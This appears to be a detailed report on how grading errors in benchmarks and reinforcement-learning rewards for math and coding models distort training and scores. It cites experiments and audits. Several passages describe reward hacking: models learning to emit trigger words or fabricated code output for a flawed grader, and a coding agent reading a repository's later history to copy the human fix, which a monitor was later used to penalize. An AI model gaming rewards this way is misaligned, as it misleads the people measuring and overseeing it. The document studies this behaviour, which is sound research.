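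A translation can also contain contradictory assumptions, which make the theorem trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction. An earlier version of a CombiBench problem was meant to require that N be the smallest period of a sequence. It required that no number below N be a period, but 0 counts as a period of every sequence, so no sequence could meet the condition.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list missing assumptions, but one of their examples is weaker than they suggest. A linear algebra textbook exercise asks for a proof that, for any linear map on a finite-dimensional space, some subspace intersects the map's null space only at zero and has the map's full range as its image. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they call essential. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses,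 so the Lean version is true even though it differs from the textbook.

Errors in formal statements can lower or raise scores. After the researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove, one model solved three of them and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. On ProofNet, another of the five benchmarks, many translations were weaker than the original problems and therefore easier to prove, so repairing them lowered scores. A wrong formal statement can easily cause a false positive, unlike a wrong number in FrontierMath.

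FrontierMath Erdős is exposed to this risk because it also accepts disproofs. If a mistranslation makes a conjecture false, a model can earn the point by disproving something Erdős never claimed. A statement that is too weak causes a similar problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle solved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. Only five problems have been solved so far, so mathematicians can read every solution and compare it with the original question. This would be impractical for a benchmark with thousands of solutions.

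Comparing a Lean statement with the original text misses some contradictions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The statement seemed faithful when translated back from Lean into ordinary language, and only a review of the proof revealed that two of the assumptions could not both be true. The team then added an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, so the assumptions are probably contradictory.

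Language models are less precise at finding mistranslations. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors Ammanamanchi and colleagues were looking for, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

The proof checker can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean meant that the `apply?` command could report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed this way. Lean's developers have fixed the bug and released a stricter checker, Comparator, which FrontierMath Erdős uses.

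Formal grading also creates a new kind of false negative, because a model may find a correct proof but fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to the Erdős unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. Epoch AI decided against using Lean for a separate collection of unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that the effort needed to formalize a solution is unpredictable and that models might exploit obscure bugs. Instead, a problem-specific program checks each solution first, and a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts in the main results.

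## How wrong rewards affect a model in training

A grading error that would change a score in a benchmark can change the model when it occurs in training, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes the model more likely to write whatever the grader accepts.

Most research on this question uses GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, or a close variant. One training step works as follows:

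1. The model writes several responses to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. GRPO calculates each response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

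### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

Suppose the model solves a problem in four of eight attempts. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one has −1. If the grader rejects one of the correct responses, the average falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The rejected response now has an advantage of −0.77, so GRPO makes a correct solution less likely.

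| Verdicts | Advantages of the correct responses | Advantages of the wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1 (all four) | −1 (all four) |
| One correct response rejected | +1.29 (three), −0.77 (one) | −0.77 (all four) |
| One wrong response accepted | +0.77 (all four) | +0.77 (one), −1.29 (three) |

A single wrong verdict changes the advantages of all eight responses. Accepting a wrong response or rejecting a correct one reduces the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong responses from 2 to 1.55.

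If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This makes false negatives harmful on hard problems. When only one of eight responses is correct, it should get an advantage of +2.65, but if the grader rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the correct response has no effect on training. On an easy problem, a false negative can create a signal where there should be none. If all eight responses are correct and the grader rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65.

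### Random errors and the factor J

Now suppose the grader makes errors at random. It rejects each correct response with probability n and accepts each wrong one with probability p, whatever the response contains. A correct response then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns p, so the difference is

J = (1 − n) − p = 1 − p − n

J also shrinks the gaps between models' scores in the formula from the first section. A perfect grader has a J of 1. In the example with one rejected response, n is 1/4 and J is 0.75. Dividing J by the standard deviation of 0.484 gives 1.55, the difference found above.

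*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what GRPO does with such rewards over many steps. If J is above 0, the share of wrong responses keeps falling, and the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with perfect rewards, though it takes longer, roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If J is 0, the rewards carry no information and the model doesn't improve. If J is below 0, wrong responses get higher rewards on average than correct ones and gradually replace them.

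They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight responses. They treated each problem's test verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| p | n | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
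| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results confirm that the outcome changes sharply around J = 0. In the last row, the grader accepted wrong programs only slightly more often than correct ones, and the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems.

Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy rewards were still less accurate, so the test doesn't confirm that they eventually reach the same accuracy as models with perfect rewards. Rad and colleagues also left out a penalty that many developers add to keep the model close to its starting point. By their analysis, a model trained with this penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training wouldn't close the gap.

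The two graders with J = 0.3 had different effects, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. They link the difference to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training. But that part of their theory predicts better results from the grader without false negatives, which did worse. The standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by, explains the difference better. When a model is right 12.8% of the time, the grader with only false negatives (n = 0.70) accepts about 4% of responses, and the standard deviation is 0.19. The grader with only false positives (p = 0.70) accepts 74%, and the standard deviation is 0.44. The theory therefore predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with the first grader. The actual gain was 1.8 times as large.

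For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same calculation favors the grader with false positives by 2.6 to 1. So the more harmful kind of random error depends on how good the model already is, and false negatives matter more for strong models, as they do for benchmark scores.

If n and p are known, one can try to correct the rewards. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − p)/(1 − n − p), the same formula that recovers a model's true accuracy from its observed score. They apply the correction after GRPO calculates the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel any earlier shift or rescaling. In tests with artificial random errors, models trained this way did almost as well as models trained on clean rewards. But the correction assumes that n and p are the same for every response.

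### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Real graders' errors follow patterns. Answer checkers reject certain formats, and model judges tend to accept certain phrases. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *systematic* if it depends on some property of the problem or the response. A model can learn to avoid such an error or to cause it.

The researchers trained models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and built specific errors into the grader. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the models answered correctly.

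| Error built into the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
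| Accepts any response with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The false negatives mostly delayed learning. Both models often used `\[`, which opens a formula in LaTeX. When the grader rejected responses containing it, the models stopped using it and then learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. They still learned even when the grader rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses.

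A delay can still lower the model's final score, because training has to end. OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of the correct answers at random. Systematic false negatives can also be impossible for the model to avoid. If the grader rejects every answer in some field of mathematics, the model has nothing to learn from in that field.

The systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the grader accepted approximate answers, the models learned to give them, and after about 50 steps nearly every response earned a reward. The responses within most groups then all received the same reward, so learning stalled well below the accuracy that a perfect grader would have allowed.

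The two words had very different effects because each led the models to answer in a different way. The models rewarded for "Certainly" started with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output. In one example, a model gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo with a series of three-word phrases as triggers. The results depended mainly on how often the untrained model used the phrase and how accurate the responses containing it were compared with the rest. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses, and those responses were less accurate than average. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt over and over, and accuracy fell to 2%. Responses containing "Let me verify" were about as inaccurate, but the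 phrase appeared in only 5.9% of all responses. The model stopped using the phrase before learning to exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

The collapse could not have been predicted from J. At the start of training, the grader that rewarded "reason step by" wrongly accepted at most about 15% of wrong responses and rejected no correct ones, so J was about 0.85. The same model reached 87.4% when trained with a grader that had random false positives and a J of only 0.5. J never fell below 0 during the collapse, because the grader always accepted correct answers. The theory behind J assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to earn a reward, but here one type always earned it and became more common during training.

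A grader with fewer false positives can do more harm in training. When the grader accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first than when it accepted both kinds. But OLMo ended up clearly less accurate, probably because the rewards pushed it to err in one direction.

These are artificial errors on a simple task, and the outcome also depends on the model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so this error didn't harm it. The error also has to be reliable, since the models didn't exploit it when "python" earned a false reward only half the time.

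Models do find such errors in real graders, however. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a model judge tended to accept stock phrases used to introduce reasoning. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty responses.

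By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found little harm from weak tests for short Python problems. Judged by a stricter set of tests, the weak tests wrongly rewarded 8.82% of responses, and close to half of those had real bugs. The weak tests inflated rewards during training by about 8 points, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. One likely reason is that the bugs had little in common. A bug that passes the tests for one problem seldom helps with the next, unlike a habit such as writing "Certainly", which a model can learn to repeat in every response.

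The false rewards were concentrated on certain tasks, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false rewards.

### Repairing false negatives in math training

The 38.5% figure for mistaken rejections in the section on math graders comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). *TinyV* had two language models recheck the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, and counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. The abstract gives the figure as a share of "model-generated responses" instead of rejected ones, which may be why later papers misread it.

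They also measured how such errors affect GRPO. Early in training, the checker marked every response wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. So about three in ten of the groups that the checker marked entirely wrong had at least one correct response that the model being trained could have learned from.

TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. It adds about 6% to training time. Xu and colleagues trained two 7B models with and without it and tested them on four sets of problems, including their own HardVerify-Math, whose answers are hard to check.

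| | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Repairing the verdicts improved the average by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but without HardVerify-Math the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The repair seems to help mainly with the type of problem that the checker had been misjudging. The checker was also known to produce false negatives on the training problems, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary collection.

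### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

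The studies measured similar losses, though they drew different conclusions. Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. When Zhu and Kang replaced half of the reference answers with wrong ones, the best algorithm they tried scored about 3 points lower than training on clean data. Lv and colleagues' result looks more impressive because their model started at 4.82%. Much of its rise may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, which a model can learn even from very noisy rewards.

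Flipped rewards and wrong reference answers also affect training differently. A flipped question rejects every correct answer and rewards every wrong one, so its J is −1. With 40% of questions flipped, the average J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and with half of them flipped it is 0. Lv and colleagues' model stopped learning at that level. With a wrong reference answer, the grader rejects nearly every response, correct or not, and rewards only those that match one particular mistake. This should do less damage per question than flipping, unless the model tends to make that mistake.

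In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they were training. During training, the model received 149% more reward on average from these answers than from the correct ones, because it already tended to produce them. It lost an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. Cai and colleagues' correction for random errors didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

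Ordinary grading errors also distorted the research on wrong rewards, because some of the "wrong" answers were correct. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from Shao, Li and colleagues, whose *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that training on nothing but wrong answers came within 5% of training on correct ones. When Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these answers, 8 turned out to be correct. They had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, used a second model to look for equivalent forms, and removed 16.4% of the data as a result. Some problems had several valid answers but only one stored, and in other cases the checker had failed to match two equivalent answers.

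When only truly wrong answers were left in the training data, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting any answer in a box.

How errors are distributed among groups of responses also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping just 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain the difference. In groups of eight, flipping 10% of individual verdicts affects 57% of groups, the chance of at least one flip among eight. These flips also create false signals in groups where all responses are correct or all are wrong. Flipping every verdict in such a group keeps its rewards equal, so the group still provides no training signal.

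Models differ in how much noise they tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

Unlike these experiments, Zhu and Kang's used errors that people had made by accident. The errors came from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model has to turn into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is the most realistic evidence that wrong references do harm, though few of the math or coding benchmarks audited so far have error rates near 62%.

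### Gains from random rewards

These studies compare training on noisy rewards with training on clean ones. A simpler method is to compare a model's scores before and after training, but Shao and colleagues showed that a higher score doesn't prove the rewards were correct. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, regardless of its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The theory predicts no systematic improvement from random rewards, because their J is 0.

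Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, a math competition held after the model's release, so the rewards probably didn't teach it any new mathematics.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one training step can change the probability of a response. They argue that clipping favors what the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a code-like style that works well on these problems.

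*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then generated calculation problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards produced at most small, unstable gains.

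Contamination probably explains part of the effect, but it may not explain all of it. Gupta and Joshi cite a third study in which random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family and the effect of clipping was judged too small to explain the gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that flawed rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of logic task, so the effect seems to depend on what a model can already do. This matters for the field because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

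They recommend testing several model families on problems newer than the models, and adding control runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows why such controls are useful. The untrained Qwen3 model solved 20.6% of the sums, and after training with the grader that accepted any response containing "Certainly", it solved 64.3%. This would look like a success without the run on correct rewards, which reached 85.6%. Most of the gain didn't require training, because the original model solved 53.3% when the researchers made it choose its words less randomly.

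## Training a coding agent on tasks with and without faulty tests

Developers train coding agents on large collections of tasks built like SWE-bench, in which the tests from old pull requests decide the reward. Pan, Wang and colleagues published one such collection, SWE-Gym, in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). It has 2,438 tasks from real Python projects. Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) audited SWE-Gym's tests, then trained the same model separately on the original and audited tasks to see how much the faults matter.

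### How a witness patch tests a test

The audit covered 2,265 usable, non-duplicate tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every *assertion* (a single check, such as that a function returns a certain value) in the fail-to-pass tests and judged whether it could reject a correct patch. They saw the task text, the gold patch and the relevant code, but not how often any model had solved the task.

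If either model suspected an assertion, a coding agent based on each model wrote a *witness patch*, which follows the task text but differs from the gold patch in the suspicious detail. For example, the issue in moto-4846 is that removing a permission that doesn't exist fails to raise an error. The hidden test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the issue never gives. Both agents' patches raised the right error with a different message, so they failed the test.

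A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a witness patch when the agent ran them and the model that wrote the patch considered it a reasonable reading of the task. The two models reviewed each other's patches and debated 374 tasks, mostly because they had disagreed or were unsure. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks.

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects a correct fix. About half of these cases involve behavior that the issue doesn't ask for.

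Running the tests shows that they reject a patch, but not that the patch is correct. The two models never agreed on 128 of the 1,091 tasks. In one of these tasks, MONAI-2454, a function mishandles NumPy arrays with zero dimensions, and the issue shows the cause using the plain number 2. The test also calls the function on the number 5. One model's argument was that the issue is only about arrays. The other's was that a fix has to cover plain numbers too, since the issue shows the problem on a plain number.

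The witness patches were sound in most other respects. Of these patches, 98.3% passed every pass-to-pass test, and 92.1% passed every fail-to-pass test that had no suspicious assertion.

### What the human checks found

Two of the researchers labeled 105 items without knowing the models' verdicts. For 45 suspicious assertions, they judged whether the task text or the code determines what the assertion requires. In 33 cases (73%), both said that neither does. Among 30 assertions from tasks that had passed the audit, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one.

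Agreement depended on the difficulty of the task, which Zhang and colleagues had measured by letting Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained, try each task eight times. Both researchers confirmed all 8 suspicious assertions from tasks the model never solved, but only 25 of 37 (68%) from tasks it sometimes solved.

The same weakness appears when the audit is compared with another team's labels. Wang and colleagues, who had found mismatched pull requests in SWE-bench Verified, also had annotators label SWE-Gym. The audit found a faulty test in 82% of the 726 tasks whose tests or patches the annotators thought went beyond the issue, and in 37% of 1,149 others. Among tasks solved only some of the time, the figures were much closer, at 46% and 25%, so the audit's verdicts are least certain for the tasks that contribute most to training.

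### Many unsolved tasks can't be solved fairly

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the task text. They accepted 184 of 588 attempted repairs and removed the tasks they couldn't repair, which I'll call flawed tasks.

In a random sample of 512 original tasks, 57 of the 77 never-solved tasks (74%) were flawed, compared with 85 of the 435 sometimes-solved ones (20%).

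Task size does not seem to explain this pattern. Larger tasks are harder and have more tests that can go wrong, but the shares were still 62% and 12% among tasks with only one fail-to-pass test. Wang and colleagues' annotators also marked more of the never-solved tasks (61%) than of the sometimes-solved tasks (21%) in the larger pool from which the sample came.

The repairs provide a more direct check. On 154 repaired tasks, the model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task after the repairs, while its results on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. The model went from zero successes to seven on moto-4846 after the error message was added to the task's text. Some of the improvement may come from hints, though. For example, the repair of dvc-4005 had to name the function that the test calls, which also reveals where to make the fix.

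In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports a similar pattern for another collection, SWE-rebench. An agent rated whole tasks by whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those that an internal Qwen model never solved. A developer who assumes that a task is difficult because its success rate is zero will therefore often be wrong.

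False positives don't follow this pattern. Qwen3.5-9B produced 1,854 distinct passing patches for the audited tasks, and 26.1% of them were false positives. The share was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty.

A patch counted as a false positive only if both models classified it as wrong and a script showed that it changed behavior that the gold patch did not change. This rule misses patches that fix only part of the problem. Another 37.3% of the patches remained undecided, so the true share could be much higher. On the other hand, when the two researchers checked 15 of the supposed false positives, one judged only 10 of them wrong and the other only 12.

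### Why dropping unsolved tasks leaves most of the harm

Many developers drop tasks that a model never solves, which saves computing time. Dropping them also removes many flawed tasks, but hardly any of the flawed ones that influence the model.

The reason is that GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with different rewards. Three training runs on the 512 original tasks produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts, and 2,365 of these had mixed rewards. The flawed tasks contributed as follows:

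| Flawed tasks | Number of tasks | Groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 (40%) | 21 (4%) |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 (60%) | 461 (96%) |

Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the flawed groups with mixed rewards, which are the ones that teach the model anything. The remaining 461 flawed groups make up 19.5% of all groups with mixed rewards.

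To estimate how many groups from flawed tasks contain a wrong verdict, Zhang and colleagues disabled the suspicious assertions and reran the tests on failed attempts. This worked fully for 20 of the 85 sometimes-solved tasks. 30% of the failed attempts on these 20 tasks then passed, and 26 of the 49 groups with mixed rewards contained at least one such attempt. If the same share holds for the other tasks, about 10% of all the groups the model learned from included a probable false negative. However, some of the newly accepted patches may be wrong, because the disabled assertions can also check legitimate requirements.

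### Rewarded for the right sentence

The task pandas-53409 shows what a model can learn from such a group. Pandas is a Python library for working with tables, and its function `read_json` accepted either a file path or the data as text. Because it was not always clear which of the two a string was, the GitHub user wence- (2023), in *ENH*, proposed deprecating text input. Users would have to wrap the text in a `StringIO` object. The request includes a code example but no wording for the deprecation warning.

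The hidden test requires two sentences word for word, starting with "Passing literal json to 'read_json' is deprecated". In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a deprecation warning. Two used the developers' sentences and earned the reward, while four others failed only this test. The average reward was 0.25, so the two successful attempts scored 0.75 above average and the other six scored 0.25 below. Training therefore made the developers' wording more likely and other reasonable warnings less likely.

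Across six groups for this task, 8 attempts earned the reward and 15 failed only the test of the warning. Eleven of those 15 passed once the researchers stopped checking the message. The model may have remembered the sentences, since the fix became public in 2023, or inferred them from similar warnings in the pandas code, though the issue did not ask it to do either.

A never-solved task also occasionally produces a misleading reward. In moto-5137, the issue asks for one function to split its results into pages, but the tests require the same change in a second function. Of 40 attempts, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed the second function, and it was the only one that earned a reward.

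### What training on audited tasks changed

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. Before training, the original and audited sets had the same number of tasks that were never solved (77) and nearly the same average success rate (48.3% and 49.8%). The third set replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks that were sometimes solved, and the fourth added new tests to the audited tasks.

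The evaluation used 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from SWE-Bench Pro V2, none from a project that appears in the training tasks. Another 100 Verified tasks were used to choose the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
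| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 points higher on Pro than training on the original tasks. These differences are only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.1 points for the original tasks on each benchmark. On either benchmark alone, a 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

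Averaging the two benchmarks gives a clearer result. The audited runs gained 2.8, 4.0 and 5.1 points, and the original runs gained 0.4, 1.5 and 2.3. If the sets were equally good, the audited runs would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from just above zero to about 5 points. Neither figure accounts for the choice of tasks. The researchers drew each set only once, and another sample might have given a different result.

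The gap also grew during training. On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, the models trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. This pattern is consistent with misleading rewards gradually harming the models, but the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

Part of the gain may come from giving the model more tasks it could learn from, and not from more accurate rewards. The audit mostly replaced flawed tasks with other tasks, so the two sets share only 314 tasks, and just 42 of the audited tasks have a repaired text. The audit also replaced never-solved tasks that were nearly impossible with ones that the model could learn to solve. These replacements accounted for 6.9% of the groups with mixed rewards, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved original tasks. Training on the same tasks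 with and without the repaired texts would separate the two effects.

The evidence that dropping never-solved tasks doesn't help is weaker, because it depends on one of the three runs, which ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points instead of 0.9, which is higher than the 1.4 points from the original tasks.

### Added tests that changed little

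The fourth set included 493 new tests for 143 of its 512 tasks, built from the scripts that had exposed false positives. On those 143 tasks, models trained with the new tests earned about 13 points less reward than models trained without them. The difference came mainly from stricter grading, since grading the other models' patches with the new tests lowered their reward by about as much. In the two runs that allow this comparison, the models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often, so the added tests hardly changed what the models wrote.

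Scores on the two benchmarks didn't change detectably either (−0.1 and +1.1 points). But training could have improved the patches without raising the scores, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them with wrong patches. If training turned ten of those wrong patches into correct ones, the model would still score 60%. Grading the patches with stricter tests, like those in *SWE-ABS*, would be a better way to detect such an improvement.

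The new tests were also a weak intervention, since they targeted only patches that broke existing behavior and caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches.

*Arctic-SWE* audited 17,861 tasks from three other collections. An agent wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the gold patch, then ran the training grader on them. The grader accepted a wrong patch in 30.0% of the tasks and rejected a correct one in another 17.6%. In one task from the image library Pillow, a function that inverts colors crashed on black-and-white images. The only test that decided the reward called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

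The team then had an agent strengthen the lenient tests and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of a 483-task subset of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

This comparison isolates the effect of the tests better than the SWE-Gym experiment does, because both runs used identical tasks. It also shows that a benchmark with some lenient tests can still show an improvement if the model learns to solve tasks it used to fail. However, each kind of training was run only once. The team considers differences below about two points normal variation between runs, so the 3.6-point gap is encouraging but not conclusive.

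In another comparison, the model did better after training on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit than after training on 7,500 others. But the audit had rejected about 91% of the others, so the result exaggerates the benefit of auditing an ordinary collection. *The Verification Horizon* also reports gains from filtering, on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual but not on SWE-bench Verified, and shows them only as training curves.

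### How much else affects the result

Zhang and colleagues tested one model with one training method for 80 steps, and a different method could change the size of the effect. The method mattered in *Arctic-SWE*, where the team first tried two public training setups on a small set of tasks and neither kept its early gains. One problem was that the software repaired malformed commands before running them, so the model earned rewards for output that should have failed.

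After fixing such problems, the team trained the 4B model on 3,606 tasks from the collection R2E-Gym without changing their issues or tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%, although the audit rated the tests as too lenient or too strict in about 36% of the R2E-Gym tasks it reviewed. Training on audited tasks from all three collections brought the score to 65.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, however, the model trained on audited tasks scored 59.7%, slightly below the 60.5% scored by the model trained on unaudited tasks. The two runs also differed in the number of tasks and some settings, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the audit precisely. The unaudited run does show that a model can improve substantially even when many of its training tasks have faulty tests.

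Accurate tests don't guarantee useful rewards either, because a model can copy the human fix, and tests can't detect the copying when the fix is correct. In one *Arctic-SWE* run with a 9B model, the project's later history was still on the machine. The model ran commands that accessed this history in about 5% of attempts at step 10 and 99% by step 200.

The Qwen team instead monitored how its model arrived at each patch and penalized suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original pull request. Without the monitor, 28.6% of attempts on three SWE-bench benchmarks passed the tests after such a shortcut, and 40.2% passed without a shortcut. With the monitor, those shares were 0.6% and 60.5%.

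## What grading errors do to scores, rankings and trends

Most people encounter grading errors through published scores. Companies use these scores to help decide which model to buy, and developers use them to help judge whether a new model is dangerous. How badly an error misleads people depends on whether they want to know a model's score, its rank or its rate of progress.

### Audits find the errors they look for

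The table compares the main audits. The shares it gives can't be ranked against each other, because some are shares of tasks and others are shares of passing patches or single answers.

| Benchmark | Items audited | How auditors chose them | Share with errors | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,699 tasks | At random | 61.1% flagged for tests that may reject valid fixes | Too low |
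| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 tasks | o3 had not solved them consistently | 59.4% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (Wang, Pradel and Liu) | 877 patches | They had passed | About 11% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified (*SWE-ABS*) | 11,041 patches | They had passed | 19.8% | Too high |
| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI's engineers) | 286 of 731 tasks | A filter had flagged them | 249 tasks, 34.1% of the benchmark | Mostly too low |
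| MATH-500, rule-based checker | 500 answers | All answers of one model | 10.4% wrongly rejected | Too low |
| MATH-500, model judge | The same 500 answers | All answers of one model | 33.6% wrongly accepted, 16.2% wrongly rejected | Too high |
| GSM8K | 300 questions | People examined those on which a model contradicted the reference | 9% | Mostly too low |
| FrontierMath | 350 problems | All, with help from AI | 42% | Too low |
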